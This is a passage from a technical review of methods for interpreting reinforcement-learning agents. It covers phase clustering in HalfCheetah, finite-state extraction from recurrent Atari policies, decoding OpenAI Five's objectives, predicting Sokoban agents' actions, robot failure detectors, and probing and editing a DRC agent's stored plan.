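| 0 | In the air, limbs extended | 1 (74%) | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 1 | Landing on the front leg | 2 (98%) | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| 2 | Pulling in the rear leg | 3 (95%) | 0.26 | 0.70 |
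| 3 | Pulling in the rear leg | 4 (98%) | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 4 | Leaning back | 5 (87%) | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| 5 | Rising into the air | 0 (51%) or 6 (45%) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 6 | In the air, leaning further back | 7 (79%) | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 7 | Landing on the rear leg or both legs | 8 (over 99%) | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| 8 | Rising | 9 (92%) | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| 9 | Rising | 0 (76%) | 0.71 | 0.82 |

The weighted average is about 0.42 nats. If the next phase were independent of the current one, the average would be about 2.24, so the order is far from random. The robot has two main cycles. The short one goes through phases 0 to 5 and returns to 0. In the long one, the robot leans too far back in phase 5, lands again in phase 7, and goes through phases 8 and 9 before returning to 0. Yasui and colleagues interpret the extra phases as what happens when the robot fails to return directly to phase 0.

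### A readable rule for each phase

Having divided the run into phases, the researchers fitted a surrogate model to the policy's actions in each one. They used an Explainable Boosting Machine, which writes each torque $a$ as a sum of separate curves:

$$a=\sum_i f_i(s_i)+b$$

Each $f_i$ depends on a single feature $s_i$, such as body height, and the algorithm builds it from many small decision trees. Plotting the curves shows how much each feature adds to each torque. In phase 0, for example, the body's height and vertical velocity strongly influence the torques, which makes sense for a robot about to land. In phase 1, when the front leg touches down, the angle of the front thigh matters more and the main output is the torque on the front foot.

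R², the share of the variation in the policy's torques that the model reproduces, ranges from 0.61 in phase 1 to 0.90 in phase 5. Yasui and colleagues attribute the low values to sharp forces at landing, which smooth curves can't follow. Missing interactions are at least as likely a cause. A neural network can express a rule such as "push harder if the body is low *and* falling fast", which a sum of separate curves can't. The researchers argue that the models only need to identify the features that matter. That is reasonable for a rough description, but the phase 1 model leaves 39% of the variation unexplained and could be missing important features. The study also doesn't compare these models with a single additive model of the whole run, so it is hard to say how much the division into phases helps.

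Phase 5 can lead to either phase 0 or phase 6, and Yasui and colleagues fitted separate models to the phase 5 states that lead to each. Both models depend on the body's tilt and the front thigh angle, but pitch velocity (how fast the body is tipping forwards or backwards) contributes much more to the torques in the phase 6 model. They conclude that the policy switches between the two cycles according to this tipping momentum.

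This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The models predict torques, not the next phase. A feature's average contribution also depends on how much the feature varies, so pitch velocity could score higher just because it covers a wider range in the states that lead to phase 6. The claim would be easy to test directly in a simulator by restoring a phase 5 state, changing only the pitch velocity, and seeing which phase comes next. Yasui and colleagues also argue that an analysis of the whole run would miss pitch velocity because it matters only in phase 5, but in their own results it also contributes strongly in phases 2 and 4.

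The "branching" after phase 5 is deterministic, because a TD3 policy always gives the same action in the same state and HalfCheetah adds no randomness after the start of an episode. The next phase depends entirely on where the state lies within phase 5, so phase 5 may be two phases that the clustering failed to separate.

### Whether the phases belong to the policy

The researchers claim more broadly that the policy "internally acquires" a phase structure. However, they clustered states, not activations, so the clustering used no data from inside the network. The policy helps produce the states, and a bad one would have produced a different graph. But any steady gait repeats itself. If a motor applied the same six torques over and over without sensing anything, and the body settled into a regular stride, the same procedure would find a clean cycle of phases. The phases could therefore come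 from the body's dynamics as much as from the network.

This network has no memory, so it could track a phase only by working it out from the current state. One could look for this by clustering the activations of its hidden layers, using the raw states and an untrained network as controls, as with a probe. It would also help to repeat the analysis on several policies that run equally well, because this study covers only one.

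The phases are also very short. Only 244 of the 4,995 transitions stay within a phase, so a typical visit lasts one step and the short cycle takes about six steps. These phases are more like moments within a stride than phases like reach or transport, which last many steps.

The same researchers address some of these problems in a May 2026 follow-up, *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*. They report that the original method gives no consistent phases for two other simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker2D. Even on HalfCheetah, it averaged 8.0 clusters over ten random seeds (standard deviation 1.8), so there is nothing special about ten clusters.

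One weakness they identify is that transition entropy rewards clusters in which the robot simply stays put. If a cluster lasts 100 steps on average and then leads to one of two others at random, its entropy is only about 0.06 nats, because "stay" is nearly always the right prediction. The follow-up replaces entropy with a score that penalises staying:

$$C_{\text{ext}}=\sum_i w_i\,(1-P_{ii})\,\max_{j\neq i}P_{ij}$$

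Here $w_i$ and $P_{ij}$ mean the same as in the entropy formula, so $P_{ii}$ is the share of steps after which the robot stays in cluster $i$. The researchers also cluster each step's state and action together with the next state and action, to separate similar postures that lead to different futures. With this change, the score rose from 0.17 to 0.46 on Ant and from 0.007 to 0.023 on Walker2D. Part of the gain is almost guaranteed by the method, because each step's features now include those of the next step.

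As written, the new score also overcorrects. An ideal structure in which every phase lasts ten steps on average and always leads to the same successor scores only $(1-0.9)\times 0.1=0.01$. For a robot arm, where transport can last dozens of steps, it may be better to count only the changes from one phase to another. In the HalfCheetah table, phase 0 has almost as much entropy as phase 5, but mainly because it often repeats. Without repeats, its entropy falls to 0.40 while that of phase 5 stays at 0.84, which makes it clearer that phase 5 is the one that branches. This measure can't choose the number of clusters by itself, though, because with two clusters each phase can only change to the other, so the entropy is always zero.

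HalfCheetah is also a convenient case because running is periodic. Yasui and colleagues leave non-repeating tasks and tasks that depend on outside events to future work.

### Clusters inside the network

Ten years earlier, Zahavy and colleagues had clustered activations directly. They studied Atari agents trained with DQN, a method that learns the value of each action, and recorded the 512 activations of the last hidden layer for 120,000 states per game. They then reduced these to a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, coloured the points by facts about the game, such as the ball's position, and looked for patterns.

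In Breakout, one region of the map contained the states in which the agent was digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall. The agent stayed in this region until the tunnel was finished, then moved to another, where the clusters differed by whether the ball was above or below the bricks. One cluster came from an emulator bug that lets the ball slip through an unfinished tunnel, which nobody listing phases in advance would have thought to include. In Seaquest, the clusters separated states by how much oxygen was left and whether the submarine had picked up a diver.

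These clusters are better evidence about the network than clusters of states are, because they show which screens it treats as similar. They still don't show that it represents a tunnel as such. Atrey and colleagues' experiment with shifted bricks is a reason for caution, because a network could separate "tunnel" from "no tunnel" by something specific to the left edge of the screen.

Zahavy and colleagues also built an automatic version. It assigns each step to a cluster together with its neighbours in time, which discourages brief jumps between clusters. It then compares clusterings with different settings on four criteria. One criterion is essentially the transition entropy of the HalfCheetah study, and *Visualizing Dynamics* (2016) also ranked models of Atari agents partly by entropy. None of 10,000 random clusterings beat the chosen one, but this test is easy to pass because consecutive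 frames look alike, so any sensible grouping would have more orderly transitions than a random one.

A more convincing test was whether the clusters could predict failure. The researchers built one model of the transitions between clusters from the best games in a training set and another from the worst. They then stopped each test game as soon as its transitions fitted the second model better. The games they didn't stop had an average reward 36% higher than the full test set in Breakout, 20% higher in Seaquest and 4.7% higher in Pacman. The order of the clusters evidently carried some information about how well a game would go.

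The DQN agents saw only a few recent frames, so their clusters could mostly reflect what was on the screen. An agent with a memory is a stricter test. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning on a Budget*, Beeching, Wolf and colleagues (2019) designed a 3D maze where an agent with a recurrent memory of 128 units has to find a red or green totem and then collect only objects of that colour. In one episode, many of the units changed abruptly when the agent first saw the totem, at step 21. A t-SNE map of 2,000 hidden states from 100 episodes showed three groups, which the researchers interpret as sub-policies for exploring, collecting red objects and collecting green ones.

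Once the totem is out of view, the agent can only know the right colour from memory, so the split into red and green probably reflects something the network has stored. Some of the split could still come from recent images, because an agent that collects red objects spends more time looking at them. The researchers could have tested this by copying a hidden state from a red episode into a green one and watching what the agent collected.

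### Turning a recurrent policy into a finite-state machine

Clustering hidden states after training leaves the original network controlling the agent. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, went further and rebuilt the policy as a Moore machine, which has a finite set of memory states, an action for each state, and a table that gives the next state for every combination of current state and observation. A recurrent network works similarly, but its hidden state is a list of continuous numbers that may never repeat exactly.

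The conversion has five steps:

1. Run the trained policy and save its hidden states and the features it extracts from each observation.
2. Train two autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, one for the hidden states and one for the features. Each unit in the compressed layer may only take the value −1, 0 or 1.
3. Insert both autoencoders into the policy, so that all memory and all observations pass through these three-valued codes.
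4. If performance drops, train the new network to match the original's action probabilities.
5. Run it again, list every code that occurs, and record which code follows which. Then merge states that are equivalent in behaviour.

In step 2, the usual activation function, tanh, would make it hard for a unit to settle near zero because it is steep there. Koul and colleagues instead used $1.5\tanh(x)+0.5\tanh(-3x)$, whose slope at zero is exactly zero, and then rounded the result. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the training procedure computes the weight changes as if there were no rounding.

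A code of 64 such units has $3^{64}$ possible values, or about $3\times10^{30}$, but a policy may visit very few of them. In Pong, about 380 memory codes occurred. Merging reduced these to three or four states with 10 to 12 distinct observations, and the machine still got the maximum score of 21. On artificial tasks where the correct machine was known, the method recovered it exactly in 11 of 12 runs.

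The results were worse for games with rare but important moments. In Breakout, the original policy scored 773 and the best machine scored 423. After clearing the first wall, the player has to press a button to continue, and the machine never did, probably because such states were too rare for the autoencoders to learn to reconstruct. A surrogate can have high average fidelity and still fail at the moment someone wants to understand.

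Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that the small machines were also harder to interpret than they looked, because merging had put very different game situations into the same state. They went back to the large machines and simplified only the diagram, for example by replacing a long chain of states without choices with a single arrow. This left the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. They then removed the branches at each decision point one by one and kept each removal if the score held up.

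In all seven Atari games studied, removing every decision point did not lower the score. The remaining machine played a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what was on the screen. In Pong, the only branching state had responded to a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, which did not affect how well the agent played.

Koul and colleagues concluded that their Pong policy needed no memory, since the current observation was enough to choose the action. Danesh and colleagues later found that a Pong policy needed no observations. Both can be right, because these versions of the games are deterministic and unfold identically if the agent acts identically. Either the screen or the number of steps so far is then enough to determine the next action. The network may therefore get its score in a different way from a machine that plays perfectly.

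The method gave more sensible results on control tasks with random starting positions. For a policy that balances a pole on a cart, the machine was reduced to two decision points, one for pushing left and one for pushing right. The switch from left to right depended mainly on how fast the pole was tipping. On a harder task, landing a spacecraft, 184 of 195 decision points remained after pruning in one machine, too many to summarise. In Atari games with added randomness, different episodes mostly went through different states, so there was no compact machine to read.

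More recent work tends to extract finite-state machines for verification. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a recurrent policy and fit a finite-state controller to its behaviour without using its activations. If a complete model of the environment is available, a program can then calculate the controller's expected performance exactly, which is generally infeasible for the network itself. But the controller's memory states need not correspond to anything in the network. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) follows the network more closely by grouping nearby hidden states, again without expert labels. Its proofs of equivalence apply to the extracted machine and extend to the neural network only under additional conditions.

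## Predicting the agent's next actions and goals

A phase label describes what an agent is doing now. A person working next to a robot arm also needs to know what it is about to do, preferably a few seconds in advance. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define two versions of this task. Action prediction means estimating the probability of each possible sequence of the next $L$ actions,

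$$P(A_{t+1},\dots,A_{t+L}\mid S_t,A_t),$$

given the current state $S_t$ and the action $A_t$ that the agent has just chosen. Event prediction means estimating the chance that something specific happens within $L$ steps. If $g$ equals 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise, this is

$$P\big(g(S_{t+k},A_{t+k})=1\ \text{for some}\ k\in\{1,\dots,L\}\mid S_t,A_t\big).$$

For the arm, "down, down, close" is an action prediction, and "the cube hits the floor within two seconds" is an event.

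Having a copy of the policy isn't enough for either task, because the policy gives an action for each state and nobody yet knows which states will come. Even one step ahead,

$$P(A_{t+1}=a\mid S_t,A_t)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid S_t,A_t)\,\pi(a\mid s'),$$

and the policy supplies only the factor $\pi(a\mid s')$. Suppose the arm is closing its fingers on the cube, and its policy is to lift if it has the cube and reopen if it doesn't. If the grasp works 90% of the time, the chance that the arm lifts next is 90%, a number that comes from the physics of the grasp and appears nowhere in the policy. The formal agent model in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) has the same limit, since it predicts future actions only for a given sequence of future observations.

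There are two ways to predict an agent's next actions and goals. One is to train a predictor on the agent's internal state, in the hope that this state already encodes part of what the agent will do. The other is to learn a model of the environment and run the agent inside it.

### Decoding objectives in OpenAI Five

Raiman and colleagues introduced a general way to decode an agent's future actions and goals from its internal state. They studied OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base. Games average 40 minutes and involve thousands of actions. Each character had its own LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Nobody gave the agents subgoals such as "take the middle tower", and the researchers wanted to know whether the LSTM's hidden state contained such plans anyway.

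The "hidden state decoders" are small neural networks that take the hidden state as input and output one number per prediction. Some predictions are about milestones, such as the character reaching a certain part of the map, destroying a tower, or losing one of its own buildings. Others are about rewards, such as gold or kills.

For a milestone, let $x_t$ be 1 if it occurs on the next frame and 0 otherwise. Working backwards in time, the training label is

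$$y_t=\max(\gamma\,y_{t+1},\,x_t),$$

so a milestone $T$ steps away gets the label $\gamma^T$. The researchers used $\gamma=1-\tfrac{1}{900}$, and the game data came at about 7.5 steps a second. An event 60 seconds away is therefore 450 steps away, and its label is $(1-\tfrac{1}{900})^{450}\approx 0.61$. At 30 seconds the label is 0.78, at 90 seconds 0.47, and at five minutes only 0.08.

For rewards, the label is a discounted sum, $y_t=\gamma\,y_{t+1}+x_t$. Two kills worth 1 point each, 30 and 60 seconds away, give a label of $0.78+0.61=1.39$. Two towers falling at the same times would give 0.78, because their label uses a maximum instead of a sum, so only the nearer one counts.

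These rules require data from the future, which the training system didn't have because it processed the game in slices of 34 seconds (256 steps) without waiting for the game to finish. When a slice ends before the milestone, the decoder's prediction at the end of the slice is used in place of the missing label. If a tower will fall in 60 seconds and the slice ends in 20, a good decoder will output about 0.72 at the end of the slice, when the event is 40 seconds away. Discounting this over the 20 seconds gives $0.85\times0.72\approx0.61$, the correct label. An untrained decoder might output 0.1 instead, which would give a label of 0.085. Such errors shrink because slices that contain a falling tower provide true labels, and the corrected predictions then spread backwards from slice to slice. Reinforcement learning algorithms train value estimates in the same way.

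The decoder's output mixes likelihood with timing. An output of 0.5 could mean that the tower will certainly fall in 83 seconds, or that it has an even chance of falling now. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem for rewards by changing the agent's value estimator to predict each of the next $N$ rewards separately. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also covers events. Chung and colleagues' definition of event prediction gives a plain probability, but only for a fixed window.

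### What the decoders predicted

Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 self-play games. They turned each output into a yes-or-no prediction, using a threshold chosen on 4,000 other games, and recorded how early the decoders first predicted each objective correctly. They report evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. Predictions came earlier for agents with more training. Accuracy for the team's own objectives peaked after about 10,000 versions of the agent, while accuracy for the enemy's objectives was still improving at the end, after 56,000 versions.

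The researchers also displayed the predictions on recordings of two games played in April 2019 against OG, then the world champions. In the first game, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the agent's team was about to carry it out. By then the predictions included towers inside the enemy base, which the team attacked 29 seconds later. In the second game, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map, and the team reached it 27 seconds later. By then the predictions included another tower at the enemy base, but after 36 more seconds an enemy character came to defend it and the decoders stopped predicting the attack.

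Some predictions were wrong. In one sequence, the decoder expected a character to die, but the character narrowly escaped. The researchers attribute such mistakes to the agent's partial view of the game and the unpredictability of human opponents.

The figure of 30 to 90 seconds is hard to interpret without a baseline. Towers fall regularly in Dota, so a decoder that gave frequent early warnings would often be right. The researchers measured the F1 score, which penalises false alarms, but they didn't compare the decoders with a predictor that uses only the game state. The decoders' improvement as the agents trained is better evidence, though well-trained agents may also just play more predictably.

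### Four kinds of agent in Sokoban

Chung and colleagues included the missing baseline. They used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. They trained four types of agent:

- MuZero has a learned world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. Before each move, it runs 100 simulations in this model and chooses the action it has explored most.
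- Thinker also has a learned world model, but it learns how to use the model for planning instead of following a fixed search procedure.
- DRC is a recurrent network with no world model that nonetheless behaves as if it plans. It solves more puzzles if it gets extra time to compute, for example.
- IMPALA, here without any memory, is an ordinary policy network that typically does poorly on puzzles requiring planning.

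The researchers then trained predictors on up to 50,000 steps from each agent. Every predictor received the current board and action, and some also received part of the agent's internal state. MuZero's predictors received the sequence of moves and imagined boards that its search had visited most, Thinker's received all its imagined sequences, and those for DRC and IMPALA received the agent's activations. For action prediction, the predictors had to give the next five actions, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. For event prediction, the researchers painted a random empty square blue, which had no effect on the game, and the predictors had to say whether the agent would stand on it within five steps.

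Access to MuZero's plan raised the share of action sequences predicted fully correctly from 40% to 87%. If errors at each step were independent, per-action accuracy would have risen from about 83% to 97%. The remaining errors are unsurprising, because MuZero searches again before every move and can change its plan. Thinker's plans helped about as much. Event prediction also improved considerably for both agents.

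For DRC and IMPALA, the activations moderately improved action prediction but did not improve event prediction. Chung and colleagues suggest that these agents ignore the blue square because it doesn't affect their reward. But they had trained the world models to reproduce the whole board, including the blue square, so the planning agents' advantage here comes partly from that choice. The same choice would be useful elsewhere if the events of interest don't affect the reward.

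The moderate gain for DRC may also reflect how the prediction target was defined. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports that linear probes on a DRC agent's hidden state predicted its action one to ten steps ahead only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The hidden state does contain plans, but it stores them by square rather than by time step, as the next section explains. Someone who probed only for the action in four steps might have concluded that the agent had no plan.

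An explicit plan is informative only if the agent acts on it. MuZero's search chooses the action, so its plan and actions are closely linked. Some recent robot policies, called world action models, output movements along with an imagined video of the near future, which can be read as a plan. Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Achieve What You Imagined*, found that the video can show a completed task while the accompanying movements fail to complete it. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, compared imagined futures with what happened when the robot carried out the movements. A closer match predicted success, with AUCs of 0.77 and 0.88 for two models. These figures exclude tasks where the pattern reversed, such as turning on a tap. In those tasks, a stuck robot often predicted its future very accurately because nothing was moving.

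### Running the agent in a learned world

DRC and IMPALA have no explicit plan, so Chung and colleagues tried simulating them. They trained a world model alongside each agent, let the agent act in it for five steps, and gave the result to the predictor. This worked better for predicting both actions and events than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker. The world model was an almost perfect copy of Sokoban, so the simulated agent did nearly the same as the real one.

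The researchers then made the world models worse in three ways. They shrank the network, which made it predict a box going through a wall. They also cancelled the agent's action at random 25% of the time. The deterministic model couldn't represent this, and the character gradually faded from the predicted images. Finally, they displayed the character up to one square away from its true position, and it vanished from the predictions.

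Model errors generally reduced the accuracy of action prediction less when the predictions used the planning agents' internal plans than when they used simulation. This is probably because a planning agent acts on its own model even when the model is wrong, so a flawed plan can still predict its actions well. A simulated agent receives distorted boards unlike any in its training and may respond in ways it never would in the real game. Results for event prediction were mixed, since a plan based on a wrong model can correctly predict the agent's moves but not their consequences. These tests used only one trained agent of each type per setting, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

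Robots are harder to simulate than Sokoban because the world model usually has to generate realistic video. The evidence comes mainly from policies trained by imitation and concerns average results over whole tasks. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between success rates in its learned model and in reality. Other models are too optimistic. In tests in *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline models tended to show a completed task after a failed grasp. Further training cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

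A world model can also predict success rates fairly well and still be wrong about how the robot fails. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the same robot policies in seven learned world models and in a conventional simulator. Across policies, the best model's success rates had a correlation of 0.60 with the simulator's, but the correlation for the stage at which policies failed was only 0.05. Between two separate runs of the simulator, the same correlations were 0.94 and 0.90. In one task, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced a policy's real success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 points.

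Errors in a world model build up over time, so a model that is unreliable over a whole task may still be good enough to simulate the next second. But anyone using one to anticipate failures should test it on failures specifically.

### Whether the decoder works out the future itself

The main doubt about predicting from internal state, as with any powerful probe, is that the decoder may compute the prediction itself instead of reading the agent's plan. An agent's hidden state in Dota probably contains the positions of nearby characters. A decoder could use these to forecast that a tower with five attackers around it will fall, without finding any plan.

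Raiman and colleagues' results illustrate the difference between a forecast and an intention. Their decoders also predicted the character's own death and the loss of its team's buildings, which the agents were presumably trying to avoid. The attack that the team called off in the second game may have been a real intention that an opponent disrupted, but a score based on what happened counts the prediction of that attack as a mistake.

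A predictor that sees only the current state is a necessary control, but it can't show whether the network has already chosen a route. In Chung and colleagues' main experiment, both the game and the agents' choice of action were deterministic. The current board therefore fully determines the next five moves of the memoryless IMPALA agent, and the agent's activations can't contain any information that the board lacks. They can only make the prediction easier, because the network has already processed the board. That processing could include choosing a route, or it could just produce a convenient description of the board. Chung and colleagues leave both explanations open. How much the activations improve prediction also depends on the predictor, since a larger one with more data could learn to do the same processing from the board alone.

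Another control is to restrict what the decoder can compute. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a language model that moves through a grid towards a goal. Their decoder predicts ten moves at once, so it can't use its guess for one move to choose the next. They also varied its size, reasoning that if the decoder were finding the route itself, larger decoders should do consistently better. A two-layer decoder did best overall, ahead of a four-layer one. The two-layer decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time from activations recorded after the model had reasoned about its move. Its best result for five moves in a row was 7.3%, from activations recorded before the reasoning.

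Random guessing, which would get five moves right about 0.1% of the time, is a weak baseline because an agent crossing an open grid often repeats its last move. A decoder that had located the agent and the goal could guess "right, right, right" without finding any plan. The argument from decoder size is also inconclusive, because the largest decoder may have overfitted its 3,000 training examples. The results fit a rough sense of direction better than a detailed plan. *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (2026) reports a similar pattern in recurrent agents, whose internal dynamics predicted broad outcomes such as overall success better than exact upcoming events.

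Predicting an agent's next action from its internal activity is most convincing when the visible situation doesn't determine that action, as in the mazes of Shchendrigin and colleagues, where the agent has to remember the cue. Most environments don't guarantee this, but a researcher can look for pairs of moments that look the same and lead to different actions. It also helps to measure how well the agent's recent movement alone predicts the action. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), which compares artificial agents with fruit flies, uses one classifier to predict the direction of an upcoming turn from internal activity and another to predict it from only the speed and rotation beforehand. In the flies, movement alone gave 60.5% accuracy, so only accuracy above that level could be evidence that internal activity carries information beyond recent movement.

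Scoring can also make a decoder look more predictive than it is, because during a long phase "no change" is nearly always the right answer. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026), a study of agents working in teams, scored the same predictions about a partner in two ways. One gave credit for naming the partner's ongoing action, and the other only for its next action. The information available to one of the smaller language models helped it recognise the partner's current action but not predict the next one. For the robot arm, the simplest remedy is again to score only the steps just before a change of phase.

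Whether a decoder needs to read a plan the agent actually uses depends on the decoder's purpose. A forecaster can be very useful without access to the agent's internals. The method in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) writes short programs that reproduce observed behaviour, and it predicted people's next steps as accurately as human observers did. But *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that two agents can behave identically in every situation observed so far and still make different decisions in a new one. A decoder that has only learned the agent's habits is therefore likely to be unreliable when conditions change. A decoder that reads a plan the agent uses has a better chance of detecting the change, but showing that the agent uses the plan requires an intervention.

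### Warnings before a robot fails

Much of the recent work on robots predicts a single event, failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small recurrent network on the activations of two vision-language-action models. An earlier approach labels every step of a failed episode as a failure, including those after the robot has dropped the object, so a detector can score well by recognising failures that have already happened. Podolinsky and colleagues trained their detector only on the steps before the failure, and counted an alarm as correct only if it was raised by the time the failure became apparent.

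The score is the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would score roughly 20%. On simulated tasks requiring a skill absent from its training data, the new detector scored 39.0%, against 30.1% for the strongest learned alternative. On new tasks that could involve familiar skills, both scored about 40%. On a real robot's unseen tasks, the new detector scored only 25.8%, so it had lost most of its early-warning ability.

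The researchers also chose the alarm threshold to meet two targets at once with 90% confidence: a maximum false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and a minimum share $\beta$ of failures caught in time. If a fraction $\pi$ of episodes fail, the chance that an alarm is genuine is then at least

$$\frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta+(1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

Suppose 20% of episodes fail, the detector catches at least 60% of failures, and it raises false alarms in at most 15% of successful episodes. In 100 episodes, this could mean 12 genuine alarms and 12 false ones, so up to half of the alarms could be false.

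The procedure sets no threshold if the detector isn't good enough, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the targets. When it did set one, both targets were met on new episodes of familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, where the mathematical guarantee no longer applies, the false-alarm target was met in only 40 to 86% of those runs. An operator who gives the robot a new kind of task therefore needs to collect new episodes and set the threshold again.

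## Reading and changing a whole plan in a Sokoban agent

DRC was the puzzling agent among those that Chung and colleagues compared. It behaves as if it plans, but its activations only moderately improved predictions of its next five moves. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* looked for the plan in a different form, found it, and changed it. The agent then usually followed the new plan. This is the most complete example of reading an intention from a policy that learned from reward alone.

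### The puzzle and the network

The Sokoban board in this study is an 8 by 8 grid in which some squares are walls. The agent pushes a box by walking into it, and can't push two at once. A box pushed into a corner can't be moved again. The reward is −0.01 per step, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off and +10 for finishing. It doesn't specify which box should go to which target, or by what route.

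DRC, short for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, has a memory laid out like the board. Each of its three recurrent layers stores 32 numbers for each of the 64 squares. A layer updates the numbers at a square mainly from those at the square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. It also receives a summary of the whole board, which lets some information travel faster. Before every move, the three layers run in sequence three times, making nine layer updates in total. Each run through the three layers is called a tick. The memory carries over from one move to the next. After 250 million training steps, the agent solved 97.3% of levels it had never seen.

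### A plan stored by square

The obvious form for a plan is a list of moves, such as "left, left, up, right". The researchers instead expected the agent to plan square by square, because what happens on a square in Sokoban depends mainly on its neighbours. They therefore asked two questions about each square of the board:

- **Agent approach direction:** will the agent step onto this square again, and if so, from which direction will it come next time?
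- **Box push direction:** will the agent push a box off this square again, and if so, in which direction will the next one go?

Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. Suppose a box is two squares to the left of a target and the agent will push it straight there. The box push direction is "right" for the box's square and the one after it, and "never" for the target. After the first push, the answer for the box's original square becomes "never", unless another box will pass through later. The answers depend on the agent's future behaviour, so the researchers could only fill them in after an episode ended.

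They fitted a linear probe for each question and each layer. Its input is $g_{x,y}$, the 32 numbers that the layer stores at square $(x,y)$. It has a vector of 32 weights, $w_k$, for each of the five answers $k$, which makes only 160 parameters in total. It uses the same weights on every square and takes no input from the memory at other squares. The training data came from 3,000 episodes and the test data from 1,000 episodes on separate levels.

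"Never" is the right answer for roughly 80% of squares in the agent's case and 90% in the boxes' case, so plain accuracy would be misleading. The researchers used the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the probe's "left" answers that are right, for example) with recall $R$ (the share of true "left" squares that it finds):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The macro F1 is the average over the five answers. A probe that always answered "never" would score below 0.2.

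| Probe input | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Memory, layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Memory, layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Raw board, same square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Raw board, 3 × 3 patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The raw-board comparison is less demanding than it looks, because a baseline probe on a single square receives only that square's contents, such as a wall or a box, whereas the memory at the same square can contain information from all over the board. Even a linear probe on the entire board would do poorly, because finding a route around walls isn't a linear problem. The comparison does show that the network has computed something about the future and stored it at the matching squares. Giving the memory probes a 3 × 3 patch barely improved them, which supports the conclusion about where the information is stored. An untrained DRC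 would have been a stricter control. The closest substitute was probing earlier versions of the agent, which showed that most of this information appeared early in training.

### Watching the plan form

The researchers had an answer for every square, so they could draw the plan on the board as arrows. The arrows mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets, and often covered the whole solution within the first few moves. Some plans had a missing or wrong arrow, more often in the agent's own path than in the box routes, but the agent nearly always corrected these mistakes later.

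The researchers tested whether the plan improves with more computation by holding the agent still for the first five moves of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. They decoded the plan after each tick and compared it with what the agent later did. The macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks in all three layers. Some of this rise is expected, because the memory starts with no information about the level and information takes time to spread across the board.

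Specially built levels give more specific evidence. Each has a box next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. If the agent works backwards from the far end, it should need more computation when the corridor is longer, and it did. It solved at least half of the levels with corridors of length 2 without extra computation, but at length 14 it needed three extra moves' worth to solve at least half. In five illustrated examples, the agent's planned path grew back from the far end of the corridor, and the plan for the first push changed when the path reached the entrance.

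The researchers describe the process as resembling a parallel bidirectional search. Several routes seemed to grow at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and the agent seemed to drop routes that turned out to be blocked. This description rests on five selected examples of each pattern, with drawings from different layers, all on levels the researchers designed to make plans easy to see. The examples show that the patterns occur, but not how often, or whether the network compares alternatives before choosing one. When the researchers removed a wall partway through an episode to open a shortcut, the plan changed in only three of the five examples shown.

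### Making the agent take the long way round

So far, all of this could be a by-product. The network might store where boxes will go, for instance to estimate future reward, and choose its moves in some other way. The researchers therefore edited the stored plan by adding a probe's weights for one answer to the memory at a square:

$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k.$$

This raises the probe's score for answer $k$ at that square by $\lVert w_k\rVert^2$. If the network reads its plan from the same direction in its memory, it should now treat $k$ as part of the plan.

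Each test level had a short route and a long route. In one set of levels, these were paths the agent could walk to reach the boxes. In the other, they were routes for pushing a box to its target. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. To make it take the long route, the researchers added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route at every step. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had taken it. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the tests with random vectors of similar size.

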